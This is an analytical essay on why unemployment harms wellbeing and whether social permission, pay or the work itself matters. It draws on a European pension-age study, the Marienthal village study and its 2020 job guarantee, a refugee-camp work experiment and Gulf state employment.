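At 50, unemployed men were almost 20 percentage points more likely to be depressed than men with jobs. Between 50 and 70, the rate of depression barely changed among employed and retired men but fell by almost 20 points among the unemployed. Wachtel's press release for the University of Southern California, *What happens when society stops expecting you to work?*, gives the gap as 23 points at age 50 and zero at 65. The 23 appears to be a mix-up, because in the paper it is the average fall in depression after pension age, as the Tinbergen Institute's *Why Life Gets Better after Age 50, for Some* (2025) reports. The straight lines fitted to the paper's data also meet at about age 70, not 65.

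Ageing alone might produce this pattern, so van de Kraats and colleagues looked at the earliest age at which a man could draw a public pension. It varied by country and year of birth. They set it at 56 for Frenchmen, because a large scheme let people who had started work very young retire then, at 61 for Swedes and at 63 for Germans born in 1950. An unemployed Frenchman of 58 has therefore watched men of his age retire for two years, while an unemployed German of 58 has five years to wait. The calculation compares how the two groups change:

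effect = change among men past pension age − change among men of the same ages whose pension age is 63 or 64

Fixed effects control for stable differences between people, such as a French man who has always been less happy than a German one. Unlike the local unemployment rate, the pension age does not move with the business cycle, and a man's chances of finding work do not fall because his neighbour becomes eligible to retire.

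Depression among the unemployed showed no clear change before pension age. It fell by 18 points in the first year or so after pension age and by about 37 points after four to five years. The average drop over all the years after pension age is 23 points, the figure misplaced in the press release.

### How depression can fall by more than the gap

The 37-point fall is the difference between the change in depression among men past pension age and the change among men still waiting to reach it. It can exceed both the gap of about 20 points and the 27 percent of unemployed men in the sample who were depressed, because it grows if depression rises among the men still waiting. With invented numbers, suppose depression drops from 35 to 15 percent among men past pension age and rises from 25 to 42 percent among men still waiting. The effect is then −20 − 17, or −37 points, although the rate among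 men past pension age fell by only 20 points.

The estimate also comes from an unusual selection of men. The analysis stops at age 62, so only men with a pension age of 56, 57 or 58 can be observed four years after reaching it. About nine in ten observations of these men come from France, and about nine in ten comparison observations come from Germany, Belgium and Switzerland. The figure of 37 therefore mostly measures how unemployed Frenchmen of about 60 changed relative to unemployed men of that age in three neighbouring countries. The figure of 18 is based on many more countries, so some of the apparent growth from 18 to 37 may come from a change in who is being compared. Only the rest can be relief that builds up as more men retire.

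Even the average fall of 23 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 37. That range is probably too narrow, because the men in the study had only nine different pension ages. With a broader comparison group of all unemployed men below pension age, the average fall was 15 points. On the full EURO-D score, without the cut-off for depression, the improvement was about 0.7 points out of 12, or a third of a standard deviation.

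The effect is unlikely to be due to chance alone. When Van de Kraats and colleagues randomly reassigned the pension ages a thousand times, at most 2.3 percent of the trials produced an effect as strong as the real one. So something does improve for these men at pension age. An improvement of 15 points is more believable than one of 37, and it would still close most of the gap at age 50.

### Who did not improve

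Men with jobs did not become less depressed when they passed pension age; if anything, their rate of depression rose by about 4 points. That fits the theory, since they had already been meeting the norm. Unemployed women did not improve either. At the start of the survey, 86 to 93 percent of men aged 50 to 54 were in the labour force, depending on the country, compared with 51 to 85 percent of women. The researchers infer that people expected less paid work from women of this generation, so reaching pension age freed them from less of an expectation. They predict a larger effect among younger women, more of whom have had careers, but nobody has yet tested this.

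The third group is men on disability benefit, and their results support the paper's theory less than the researchers suggest. The researchers expected no improvement, because people already excuse a disabled man from working, and they found none. But depression among these men rose by 36 points in the comparison that gives a 23-point fall for unemployed men, and the rise is statistically significant. With the broader comparison group, the rise was 11 points and could be chance.

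The theory gives no reason for disabled men's mental health to get much worse when their contemporaries retire. The result probably comes from the method, which can produce large estimates from small groups of men in different countries whose mental health was already diverging. The decline could also be real and have another cause. An earlier paper with the same title, by van de Kraats, Galama and Lindeboom (2022), put disabled and unemployed men in one group and reported that the group improved, so the result for disabled men has changed between versions. These problems are a strong reason to distrust the exact size of the fall among the unemployed, but a weaker reason to doubt that it happened.

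### What pension age changes

Reaching pension age could help an unemployed man in several ways. More men his age have stopped working, he can call himself retired without anyone questioning it, he may have a pension, and the job centre may leave him alone.

A higher income is the easiest of these explanations to rule out. The men in the ten-country study drew no pension, and their other benefits did not increase when they passed pension age. Security is harder to rule out. Van de Kraats and colleagues reasoned that if the prospect of a pension brought relief, poorer men should gain more from it, but they found almost identical falls among men with above-average and below-average savings (24 and 25 points). However, each figure has a margin of error of nearly 20 points. They also argue that relief about money should grow steadily as the normal retirement age approaches, rather than begin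 at the early one. But men can first claim a pension at the early age, so the security of having that option could begin then. The German retirees don't settle the matter either, because they all received pensions.

More social contact doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The unemployed men were no more likely after pension age than before to volunteer, take a course or go to a club, a church or a political meeting. However, the survey's questions about these activities changed between years, and the combined measure misses informal contact, such as having coffee more often with a friend who has just retired. None of the paper's checks deals with job search.

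That leaves the number of men who have stopped working and how acceptable it is to stop. The distinction matters because automation would certainly change the number but might not change the acceptability. The 2022 version uses a definition from the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which a social norm consists of a common behaviour, a shared belief that people ought to behave that way, and informal punishment for those who don't. Mass joblessness would end the common behaviour, but the belief and the punishment would end later, if at all. A pension age is a public declaration that people above it are no longer expected to work.

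The ten-country figures suggest that the declaration matters more. In the first year or so after pension age, the share of men who had retired rose by only 6.6 percentage points relative to the comparison group. If their example alone had lowered depression among the unemployed by 18 points, each one-point rise in the share retired would have lowered it by nearly 3 points. In the English neighbourhoods that Howley and Knight studied, a 15-point rise in joblessness reduced the wellbeing gap by only a fifth. Depression and average distress are different measures, and the 18-point figure may be too high, but no plausible correction would make the two results similar. A retired neighbour seems to relieve an unemployed man far more than an unemployed neighbour does, presumably because everyone approves of the retired neighbour not working.

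How the men described themselves suggests the same thing. After pension age, the share of unemployed men who called themselves retired rose by 10 to 21 points, depending on the comparison group, although none of them had a pension. No official had given them that label; they adopted it when it became believable for a man of their age. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study does not show that the men who began to call themselves retired were the ones whose depression lifted.

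A better test would use places where many older people stop working but no pension system sets the date. According to Wachtel, the researchers plan to study countries without formal retirement institutions, and to compare countries with high and low unemployment. If older jobless men recover there too, the example of other people not working matters more than the ten-country figures suggest.

### Choice and permission

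Chan and colleagues give a different reason why pensioners do well. They write that retirees' wellbeing is generally high as long as they left work voluntarily, and choice is their first lesson for an economy transformed by AI. Research on people who retire from jobs partly supports them. Several studies that Hetschko and colleagues review found no average change in life satisfaction among people who retired willingly. Their own finding that workers' life satisfaction stayed flat when they retired also describes willing retirees, because they left out anyone who hoped to return to work.

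But choice cannot explain why unemployed people feel better when they retire. German law obliged people on means-tested benefits to claim a pension as soon as they qualified, so many of those in the survey had little say in when they retired. Hetschko and colleagues report in a poster that the gain was even larger for people whose retirement was imposed on them.

Nor does choice protect people who leave work at an age when others expect them to have a job. If Said's figure of 64 percent is right, choice spares them only about a third of the harm. The cases line up like this:

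| Case | Did the person choose it? | Do others accept it? | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker retires willingly | Yes | Yes | No change on average |
| Worker is pushed into retirement | No | Yes | Worse than after willing retirement |
| Unemployed person has to claim a pension | No | Yes | Rises |
| Worker quits in mid-career | Yes | No | Falls, by Said's figure 64 percent as much as after a forced exit |
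| Worker loses a job in mid-career | No | No | Falls sharply |

These people differ in many other ways; some of those who retire against their will are ill, for example. The 64 percent is also a single figure, and the research on willing retirees contains nothing like it. Still, the table suggests that choice matters when there is a job to lose, which is why a man pushed out at 62 may resent it while a man unemployed since he was 58 is glad of the pension. It also suggests that permission not to work matters afterwards, for as long as the person goes without work.

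Automation would begin with people losing jobs they wanted to keep. The closest comparison is with workers pushed into retirement, who are no longer expected to work but would rather have kept working. This evidence suggests that a society that accepted joblessness would spare displaced workers some of the later shame, but not the initial loss.

### Retired at forty

The youngest pension age for men in the ten-country data is 56, so whether a government could give the same relief to a forty-year-old displaced by software is mostly guesswork. Retirement works as an excuse partly because it depends on age, so neighbours can't infer from it whether a man was good at his job. Most people also think a pensioner has earned the rest. If a forty-year-old received a special pension for workers replaced by software, his neighbours would know why he had stopped working, and he would have paid in for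 only perhaps eighteen years.

A forty-year-old who accepted the title of pensioner would also give up more than a man of 61. Hetschko and colleagues remark of unemployed people that "it is hope that keeps them unhappy while unemployed". The hope of another job may be worth losing at 61, but at 40 it stands for twenty-five years of work. Clark and his co-authors found that unemployed German men with good job prospects were almost as satisfied as men in secure jobs, so hope does little harm when it is realistic. The forty-year-old would be trading something valuable for peace of mind if there was still suitable work, but he would lose much less if there was none.

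Some reasons for being out of work in middle age are respectable, and the pandemic's furlough schemes briefly added another. Keeping house was the most common in the European survey. Among women aged 50 to 70 whom the researchers counted as unemployed, 64 percent called themselves homemakers. Among people in their early fifties, the gap in mental health between the jobless and the employed was much smaller for women than for men. Only 0.3 percent of all the men surveyed called themselves homemakers. The law didn't prevent other men from using the word, but they presumably did not think anyone would accept it from a man.

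Governments have more control over the pension age, and several of these countries were raising it during the study. Van de Kraats and colleagues point out that this prolongs the period in which a jobless man of 60 feels he should be at work, a harm that pension ministries do not count. They also argue that compulsory job search and training may help an unemployed person feel he is doing what others expect, but reinforce that expectation for those who will never find a job. If automation reduced the number of jobs year after year, more people would be in that second group. Lowering the pension age a few years at a time would give more people the permission not to work that already seems to help unemployed men who reach it, though it would not help a graduate of 25.

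## Marienthal: a village without work in 1931 and a job guarantee in 2020

In Marienthal, a village about twenty miles southeast of Vienna, the textile mill closed one department after another between July 1929 and February 1930, and most people of working age lost their jobs. Unlike older people with a pension, they had no social permission to stop working. The company kept sixty men on to pull down part of the plant. One member of the workers' council turned down one of these jobs because he did not want to help destroy the mill.

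By January 1932, 367 of the village's 478 families had nobody in work, and all but nine of those lived on unemployment relief. Another 93 families had at least one working member, and 18 lived on pensions or other allowances. (The University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study* agrees that unemployment affected about three quarters of families but puts only about half of the workers out of work.)

Austrian socialists were arguing at the time about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary. Marcus, in *Austria*, reports that the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested studying the village to settle the question. A team from a new research institute in Vienna studied Marienthal from late 1931 to May 1932, and Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel published the results in *Marienthal* in 1933. Jahoda later developed her theory of the latent functions of work partly from this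 study.

### Unlimited time

The team opened a file on every family. They took down the life histories of 62 people, had 80 fill in a timetable for one day, and persuaded about 40 families to record a week of meals. To help the villagers and get them to talk, the team also handed out about 200 pieces of second-hand clothing, ran a sewing course and offered free medical consultations. The researchers saw inside a hundred homes when they asked families which clothes they needed.

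Researchers in Marienthal watched from a hidden spot at a window and counted how often people walking along the main street stopped. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, but only five of 32 women did. Among people who didn't stop, more than half of the men walked at about two miles an hour, compared with about a quarter of the women. Most men no longer carried a watch.

The men's timetables were nearly empty. One 33-year-old man entered only "go home" for the hour between five and six, though the walk was about 300 yards. He described part of his morning as "in the meantime midday comes around". On a typical afternoon, 41 percent of the men did nothing in particular and another 16 percent sat in the workers' club.

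Most of the women had housework, which gave their days a timetable, and Jahoda and colleagues call them unpaid rather than unemployed. Yet nearly all of them wanted to go back to the mill, even those who remembered doing housework half the night after a full shift. They said they wanted to return not only for the money but also because they felt shut in at home. So a structured day did not replace the job for them, and they seem to have missed company most.

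Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, even though nearly everyone now had time to read, the library had stopped charging for loans, and it had recently bought more books. The number of volumes per reader fell from 3.23 to 1.60, which would account for the whole drop, so about as many people as before were probably borrowing half as much. Jahoda and colleagues, who report these figures, instead attribute the drop mainly to a fall in the number of readers.

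### Political withdrawal

The answer to Bauer's question was fairly clear. People became less politically active. Marienthal had been a socialist stronghold where people liked going to meetings and occasionally fought after them. Between 1927 and 1931, the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its local members and the German nationalist athletic club lost half. Subscriptions to the party's serious newspaper fell by 60 percent between 1927 and 1930, even though the unemployed could buy it for four groschen a copy. Subscriptions to a lighter paper with the same politics fell by only 27 percent, although it cost ten groschen. Only seven of the 37 members of the local Young Socialist Workers were unemployed.

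Most of the organisations that kept or gained members offered a financial benefit. The cycling club, which helped with compulsory insurance, held steady, and the socialist cremation society, which spared families the cost of a funeral, grew by 19 percent.

Cost can't explain much of the withdrawal, because the organisations had cut their fees to almost nothing for unemployed members. Emigration can't explain much of it either. Only sixty people, about 4 percent of the population, had left since 1930, though they were mostly young and probably among the most energetic. The glee club's loss of 62 percent is a special case, because many of its members were office staff who moved away when the mill closed.

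People kept voting as they had before. Turnout stayed above 90 percent, though the law required people to vote, and the Social Democrats' share was 80 percent in 1929 and 79 percent in 1932. Officials from every party told the researchers that political hostility had faded. The 1932 campaign was heated elsewhere in the country, but in Marienthal it led to nothing worse than some torn posters. Jahoda and colleagues suggest that shared misfortune had calmed people, but they were careful not to predict that the calm would last, and a branch of the Nazi party had recently opened in the village.

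Villagers had stopped blaming people for having no job, but some now blamed neighbours for doing paid work while on relief. Such work could end a person's relief, and the authorities received 28 anonymous reports of it from Marienthal in 1930 and 1931, up from nine in the two years before. Most of the 28 turned out to be false. Many more people were on relief by then, so the rise doesn't show that villagers had become more spiteful, but the reports do show that some still kept watch on their neighbours.

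### Resigned, but how unhappy?

The researchers sorted a hundred families into four groups. Unbroken families still made plans and looked for work. Resigned families kept the house in order and the children clean but expected nothing more from life. Families in despair also kept order, but were deeply depressed and constantly compared the present with the past. Apathetic families had given up on everything, including the children. Income below is in schillings a month per adult man, counting women and children as fractions of a man.

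| Attitude | Families among the hundred | Estimated share of the village | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 16 | 23% | 34 |
| Resigned | 48 | 70% | 30 |
| In despair | 11 | 2% | 25 |
| Apathetic | 25 | 5% | 19 |

The hundred were the families most in need of help. To estimate figures for the whole village, the researchers assumed that the hundred included every family in despair or apathy, and that the other 378 families split between unbroken and resigned in the same proportion as the hundred. They knew the whole village and thought this fitted, but they did not classify the 378 individually. In a foreword to the 1971 English edition, Lazarsfeld conceded that their sampling was probably never very good and that they had built the categories by intuition.

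Marienthal should be a strong case for the norm effect, because few neighbours could look down on anyone. Jahoda and colleagues came close to stating the idea seventy years before Clark tested it. They suspected that despair would set in at a higher income where only some people lose their jobs, because people compare themselves with those around them. One widow with three children, who had envied other women since her youth, minded her life less now that theirs had become much like it. Another woman said she had at first thought her husband was the only man who couldn't find work, and had kept sending him out to look.

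The first months had also been the worst. The wrestling and football clubs shut down and started again a year later. The theatre club's president said that in 1929 people thought they would starve. The club put on four productions that year and ten in 1930.

But the researchers had no comparison village where half the people had work, and they did not ask anyone to rate their life from 0 to 10. If they had asked, the answers might well have surprised them. They defined resignation partly by a feeling of relative wellbeing, and their notes from the workers' club describe an evening of tall stories, including one in which a man turned a tiger inside out. In a 1932 article, Lazarsfeld explained that people's wants had shrunk along with their means, so they did not feel the full force of their hardship. The children's Christmas wishes had shrunk too. They would have cost 12 schillings on average,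 compared with 36 for children in the surrounding villages, and almost a third of the children wrote theirs in the conditional, with openings like "If my parents weren't out of work".

Lowered expectations like these could narrow the wellbeing gap even if people felt no less ashamed, and the change could have looked like an improvement in a survey with a single question about satisfaction.

The norm of working had not disappeared either. About half of the men who filled in a timetable gave their occupation as "unemployed", so they no longer hid it, but the researchers had the impression that people were ashamed to admit how long they stayed in bed. The mill had been closed for only two years, and the village was half an hour's walk from a railway station with trains to Vienna. Children in nearby villages wrote in school essays that they were glad their parents still had work. The hopeful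 case made by Chan and colleagues depends on a whole society no longer living by work, and Marienthal was one village in a society that still did.

### Hunger as the rival explanation

The villagers were also very poor. Their relief averaged about a quarter of normal wages and lasted 20 to 30 weeks. A smaller emergency payment followed for 22 to 52 weeks, then stopped. When a dog or cat disappeared, its owner did not report it, because somebody had probably eaten it. One boy missed eight days of school because he had no shoes.

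The income column in the table supports this explanation. Each step down in mood goes with a fall of about four to six schillings in monthly income, and Jahoda and colleagues thought they could predict roughly when a family would drop into the next group. A difference of five schillings determined whether a family could buy sugar or have the children's shoes mended.

Low mood probably also caused some of the low income. In one apathetic family, the husband had never worked regularly and so had no claim to relief. Others had been poor and troubled, often with an alcoholic father, long before the mill closed. Families on relief averaged about 42 schillings a month, more than any of the four groups, presumably because the groups came from the hundred neediest families. If income affected mood as strongly as the researchers believed, the better-off families should have included a larger share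 of unbroken ones, yet the researchers estimated the same share. Either Marienthal was more hopeful than their 23 percent suggests, or income mattered less once a family was above the worst poverty.

Lack of money doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because people were more desperate at the beginning than two years later, even though their savings, clothes and benefits ran down month by month. Poverty also can't directly explain why they stopped borrowing free books, although worrying about food makes it hard to concentrate on a novel.

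The benefit rules did more direct damage by making part of the idleness compulsory. One man lost his relief for earning a little by playing the mouth organ, and a woman lost hers for delivering milk in exchange for some of the milk. People displaced by automation might have a decent income that they could keep whatever they did, and Marienthal offers no evidence on how they would spend their days. It does show that free time, company and a shared excuse for not working were not enough to keep poor people active.

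In his foreword, Lazarsfeld puts much of the blame on paying people to do nothing, and contrasts it with the New Deal, which gave unemployed Americans public work. Jahoda had reached a similar view much earlier. She went back to Marienthal late in 1933, when an authoritarian government was putting the unemployed into a labour service. She opposed almost everything else the government did, but argued for this scheme because she thought only work could counter the resignation.

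### A guaranteed job in the same place

Ninety years later, the public employment service tried something like her remedy there. From October 2020 to March 2024, it guaranteed a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been out of work for nine months or more. Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped to design the scheme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

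Participants first had to attend about eight weeks of training and counselling to keep their benefits. They could then turn down a job offer without penalty, but nobody did. Some took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. Most worked for a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, looked after gardens and children, helped elderly residents and planned a cycle path. They earned at least the collectively agreed minimum for the work, around €1,500 a month, when the average wage in the municipality was about €3,300. The organisers fitted hours and tasks to people's health and family duties. Of the 112 people who became eligible over the whole period, 80 found a job.

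Kasy and Lehner ran an experiment with the first 62 participants. They matched people in 31 pairs by age, sex, education, health, migration background, benefit level and past unemployment, and drew lots within each pair. The winner started training in October 2020 and work in December, and the other started four months later. A survey in February 2021 compared people who had a guaranteed job with very similar people who were about to get one.

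All the outcomes below except income run from 0 to 1, and higher is always better. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if the programme had no effect.

| Outcome, February 2021 | Gain from having the job | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €392 | below 0.001 |
| Economic security | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| Wellbeing | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Social recognition | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Regular activity | 0.11 | 0.06 |
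| Social contact | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Shared purpose | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Symptoms of depression | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Social status | −0.01 | 0.61 |

People with jobs had more money, felt more secure and were more satisfied. Kasy and Lehner also count time structure, social contact and shared purpose among the large benefits in their conclusion, but their estimates don't support that, since each of these three gains could be zero. Recognition, the part of Jahoda's theory that depends most on other people's opinions, rose more than the others, as one would expect from the work norm. With only about twenty people in each group, though, the difference between 0.14 and 0.05 could easily be chance. The p-values also test only for improvement. Testing for harm as well would roughly double them and put wellbeing and recognition just outside the usual 5 percent limit. The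 survey also took place during the pandemic, when hardly anyone had much social contact.

### The promise of a job

The people waiting for their jobs knew that work was coming, so they don't represent ordinary unemployed people well. Kasy and Lehner therefore also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns that had no guarantee. Those still waiting in Gramatneusiedl rated their social status 0.12 higher than people in these towns did, and reported a more favourable change in their wellbeing, by 0.14. The job itself seemed to add nothing to status because much of the gain had come before people started work.

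Only about a third of the people approached in the other towns responded, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the draw. But they fit the German finding that unemployed men with good prospects are almost as satisfied as men in secure jobs. They also fit the idea of shame, since someone due to start work in April can say so when people ask what he does.

A second survey took place in February 2022, when both groups had been eligible for jobs for at least ten months. It found lasting gains over the other towns in economic security (0.12), social status (0.13) and the combined index of what work provides (0.13). The advantage in income had shrunk to about €136 a month, with a wide margin of error. If that figure is right, the benefits did not depend on a large rise in pay. They may still have depended on reliable pay, as Fryer's theory would predict.

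The study compared the town as a whole with a weighted average of similar municipalities whose unemployment had followed the same course over the previous decade. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to below 1 percent. Total unemployment fell by about one point, though several comparison towns with no programme had larger falls. Short-term unemployment did not clearly rise, so the guaranteed jobs probably did not replace ordinary ones one for one, though they may have replaced a few.

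The June 2025 version follows employment and spending to the end of the programme. Over three and a half years, the original participants worked an average of 771 days, compared with 216 for similar people in the other towns. Nearly all of the difference came from subsidised jobs. Unsubsidised employment rose by 17 percent, or 29 days. Public spending was €1,092 a month per person, compared with €850 in the other towns, where most of the money went on benefits.

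The wellbeing results stop in February 2022, so they don't show how people felt when the guarantee ended two years later. This gap matters because losing a guaranteed job might hurt as much as losing any other.

### Larger programmes

Evidence from elsewhere is broader but includes less about how people feel. Kasy and Lehner cite an experiment in which a reform of India's rural job guarantee brought large benefits to the wider local economy without reducing private employment. Chan and colleagues describe research on the Civilian Conservation Corps, which put unemployed young Americans to work on conservation projects during the Depression. Taking part added about a year to their lives and 4.6 percent to their lifetime earnings. A randomised trial of a similar programme in the 1990s, Job Corps, had similar results. The young men of the 1930s also grew taller, which suggests that some of the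 benefit came from regular meals.

The Corps operated during mass unemployment, but people expected ordinary jobs to come back. In Gramatneusiedl, unemployment was only about 3 to 5 percent during the programme, and the first 62 participants came from a labour force of around 4,000. If machines took half of the jobs there, the municipality would have to find useful work for about 2,000 people instead of 62, and it has a limited number of projects like refurbishing a museum. Taxpayers elsewhere in Austria could easily pay for the small programme, but a national one would need money from whoever owned the machines.

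The trial also can't separate the effects of the work from those of the wage, because nobody received the extra €392 without working. Participants in Gramatneusiedl got a wage, a job, counselling and an end to the job centre's demands all at once. An experiment in a refugee camp, by contrast, paid people without giving them work.

A guaranteed job might also be worth more or less to the person who has it if few other people worked. In Gramatneusiedl, taking one meant joining the great majority of adults who worked. If jobs were rare, the same job might earn more respect for its rarity, or less because everyone knew a machine could do it better. Childcare and help for elderly neighbours would probably suffer less from that comparison than carpentry, since part of their value comes from having a person there.

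The trial is more informative about whether people lose the wish to work. The first 62 participants had been unemployed for about four and a half of the previous ten years, and nearly a third had a recorded health condition. If long unemployment made people content without a job, some of them should have turned one down, but they accepted when offered jobs that suited them. They did stand to earn more by accepting, and they lived among neighbours with jobs. Even so, the resignation that the researchers saw in 1932 need not be permanent.

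## A refugee camp and the Gulf monarchies: lives without market work, poor and rich

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that separated the effect of work from the effect of pay, which the Austrian job guarantee could not do. The experiment took place in the camps of southern Bangladesh, where about 780,000 Rohingya arrived in late 2017 after fleeing ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. Bangladesh bars these refugees from formal employment, and military checkpoints make it risky to look for informal work outside the camps.

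### Equal pay, with and without work

The researchers recruited 745 people aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the past two weeks but were willing to. About 30 percent were women. The participants lived in 149 blocks of the camps, five to a block, and the researchers assigned whole blocks at random. Participants in 83 blocks got a job, those in 33 got the same money without a job, and those in the remaining 33 got very little.

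The job was to walk through the block four times each working day and mark on a sheet of drawings how many of fifteen neighbours were praying, napping, queueing for rations or sitting idle. This took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average, for eight weeks over the winter of 2019–20. Workers earned about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The cash group received 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey, and the control group received 50 taka for the same survey. A payment of 450 taka was more than twice the average participant's savings and probably enough to double what a refugee could consume.

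The table gives each group's gain over the control group after eight weeks, in standard deviations. Higher is always better, so a positive number for depression means less depression. The p-values are for the difference between the work and cash groups.

| Outcome | Work | Cash | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.21 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
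| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Sociability | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 | 0.002 |
| Sense of control | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Sense of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Work improved every outcome in the table. Cash raised life satisfaction nearly as much as work did, but had no detectable effect on the other outcomes. At the end, 84 percent of the control group screened positive for depression, and the rate was ten percentage points lower among the workers. The share with moderate or severe depression fell by five points, from 31 percent, though that could be chance. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which are harder to fake than positive answers to one's employer. For comparison, a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers in the same camps reduced depression by 0.15 standard deviations.

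After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70 percent would work for nothing. When the researchers offered these volunteers 200 taka to answer a short survey instead, most still preferred the unpaid work. Those who did were 55 percent of all the workers according to the paper's detailed account, but 66 percent according to the abstract by Hussam and colleagues. Nearly everyone who had asked for the extra week completed it.

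### Why this is a hard test

If unemployment hurts mainly because other people work, having a job should do little for well-being in a place where few people have one. Only 11 percent of the participants in the refugee camp study had worked in the past month. In Clark's formula, shame is proportional to the share of other people in work, so at that level a jobless person would feel about a ninth of the shame felt in a town with 5 percent unemployment. This exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers chose people without recent work, and a larger share of people in the camps as a whole must have been working. But even if 30 percent of adults had been working, the shame would be only about a third of the town's level under the formula.

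Everyone in the camp also had a good reason for not working, because the law barred them from employment. The two groups received equal pay and spent and saved similar amounts, so money can't explain the difference between them.

Yet the job reduced depression scores by 0.23 standard deviations more than the same money did. In the pooled studies of ordinary labour markets, finding work again reduced symptoms by 0.19. The scales and the people differ too much for a close comparison, but the camp job had its effect with only seven or eight hours of work a week. The scarcity of jobs in the camp had clearly not removed most of the benefit of working.

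The experiment doesn't measure the effect of the norm. That would take a second camp, similar in other ways, where most people worked. The value of a job might have been even larger there.

### The norm they brought with them

Defenders of the norm effect can reply that two years in a camp is too short for a norm to fade. Nearly three quarters of the participants had worked in Myanmar. PIDE's *The Psychosocial Value Of Employment*, a summary of a talk by Hussam, reports that when people in the camp are asked how to help them, they answer, "help us go back home and give us work".

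The best evidence for this reply comes from how participants ranked themselves within their family, on a scale where the person who brought the family the most value counted as a ten. Men with the job rated themselves 0.12 standard deviations higher than men in the control group did, and men with cash rated themselves 0.08 lower. The difference between the job and cash groups is statistically significant, though neither group differs significantly from the control group. Women given either the job or cash rated themselves slightly higher than women in the control group. After Hussam and colleagues adjusted for family rank, the job made almost no difference to how people ranked themselves in the wider community.

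So their families' judgement seems to have been the one that mattered to these men. Most were married, and their wives and parents had grown up with the same idea of a breadwinner, which the joblessness around them apparently had not changed. If automation removed most jobs, families could likewise go on expecting men to provide long after the neighbours had stopped caring.

But shame can't be the whole explanation. The workers' wellbeing fell by about 0.1 standard deviations with each day since their last shift, even though they were still employed on their days off. That points to something in the activity itself, but the evidence doesn't support several obvious explanations. The workers reported no less idle time than the cash group, and people who had been the most idle before did not benefit more. Some workers received a calendar of all their shifts in advance, which should have helped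 if a predictable timetable mattered, but it made no difference. The extra conversations that workers reported took place mostly on days off.

Six weeks after the job ended, the former workers still felt better than the control group, by 0.16 on a shorter index, while the cash group did not. This lasting gain is hard to reconcile with a benefit that shrinks from one day to the next. New jobs don't explain it, because the former workers were, if anything, less likely than the control group to have worked in the past month. The gain in life satisfaction had vanished among both the former workers and the cash group.

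### How far the camp result carries

Everyone in the experiment had said they were willing to work, so the sample excluded people who were content without a job. Participants also watched the draw and knew what the other groups would get. Some people in the cash group may have been disappointed not to get a job, which would make work look better by comparison.

The violence they had fled is a bigger problem. Of the 745 participants, 654 had lost a relative or someone from their community. The job reduced depression in this group but had no visible effect among the other 91. That second group is small, so the difference may be chance. If it's real, the job may have helped mainly by distracting people from what they had seen. A laid-off accountant would have less to be distracted from and far more to do than someone who can't legally leave a camp.

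The job was also pleasant by most standards. The work was light, the employer was kind and nobody risked dismissal. It did demand some care, since workers made many mistakes at first and few after the second week. Eight weeks is long enough for the first excitement to pass but not for boredom to set in, and we don't know how the same people would feel about counting their neighbours after five years.

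### Government jobs in the Gulf

Rich states have also had to decide what to do with citizens whose labour they hardly need. Ahmed (2012) noted in *Meeting the Employment Challenge in the GCC* that oil and gas produced large budget surpluses in the six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) while employing less than 3 percent of the labour force. Such a state could pay its citizens not to work.

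The Gulf monarchies share their wealth with citizens mainly through government jobs. *The End of the Old Social Contract in the Gulf* (Hertog, 2023) describes these jobs as by far the largest channel, ahead of cheap energy, free schooling and free health care. Since the oil boom of 1973, most male citizens have expected a secure, reasonably paid government job sooner or later, and governments have hired many more people than they need. *The GCC's National Employment Challenge* (Hertog, 2014) ranks Gulf citizens among the people in the world most dependent on state employment.

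The most recent comparison of all six Gulf monarchies is GLMM's *GCC*, a table compiled from national statistics for 2017 and 2018. It reports that the government employed 84 percent of working citizens in Kuwait, 83 percent in the Emirates and 81 percent in Qatar. The share was about 45 percent in Oman and Saudi Arabia and 34 percent in Bahrain. These figures exclude citizens without jobs.

Foreigners do most of the market work in the Gulf monarchies, holding up to 99 percent of private-sector jobs in some of them, according to KAS, a German political foundation. Their role is roughly the one machines would have in an automated economy. However, citizens can compare themselves with foreign labourers and feel fortunate, a reassurance that software would not give them, and this may matter for wellbeing. *Reforms or deforms* (2025), a study of the Emirates, describes citizens' unease as the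 distance between them and foreign workers shrinks, with some fearing that the roles will reverse. It links this to falling benefits and the push into insecure private jobs.

### Are they happy?

Chan and colleagues treat the Gulf as evidence that state-provided jobs can sustain high wellbeing, but the support for this is thin. They rely on research that found public employees in Arab countries reported more happiness and life satisfaction than private employees. That research covers Arab countries in general and, unlike the camp experiment, doesn't compare people who have undemanding jobs with people who receive the same money without working.

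Pay could explain much of the difference. By Hertog's figures, citizens earned 17 percent more in public jobs than in private ones in Kuwait in 2015, 45 percent more in Saudi Arabia in 2020 and 59 percent more in Bahrain in 2022. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that public jobs are also safer and have lighter hours. A Bahraini government clerk may be happier than a Bahraini shop assistant because the shop assistant has a bad job, competing with migrants who will work for far less. People who work for an authoritarian government also have reasons to say in a survey that they are satisfied.

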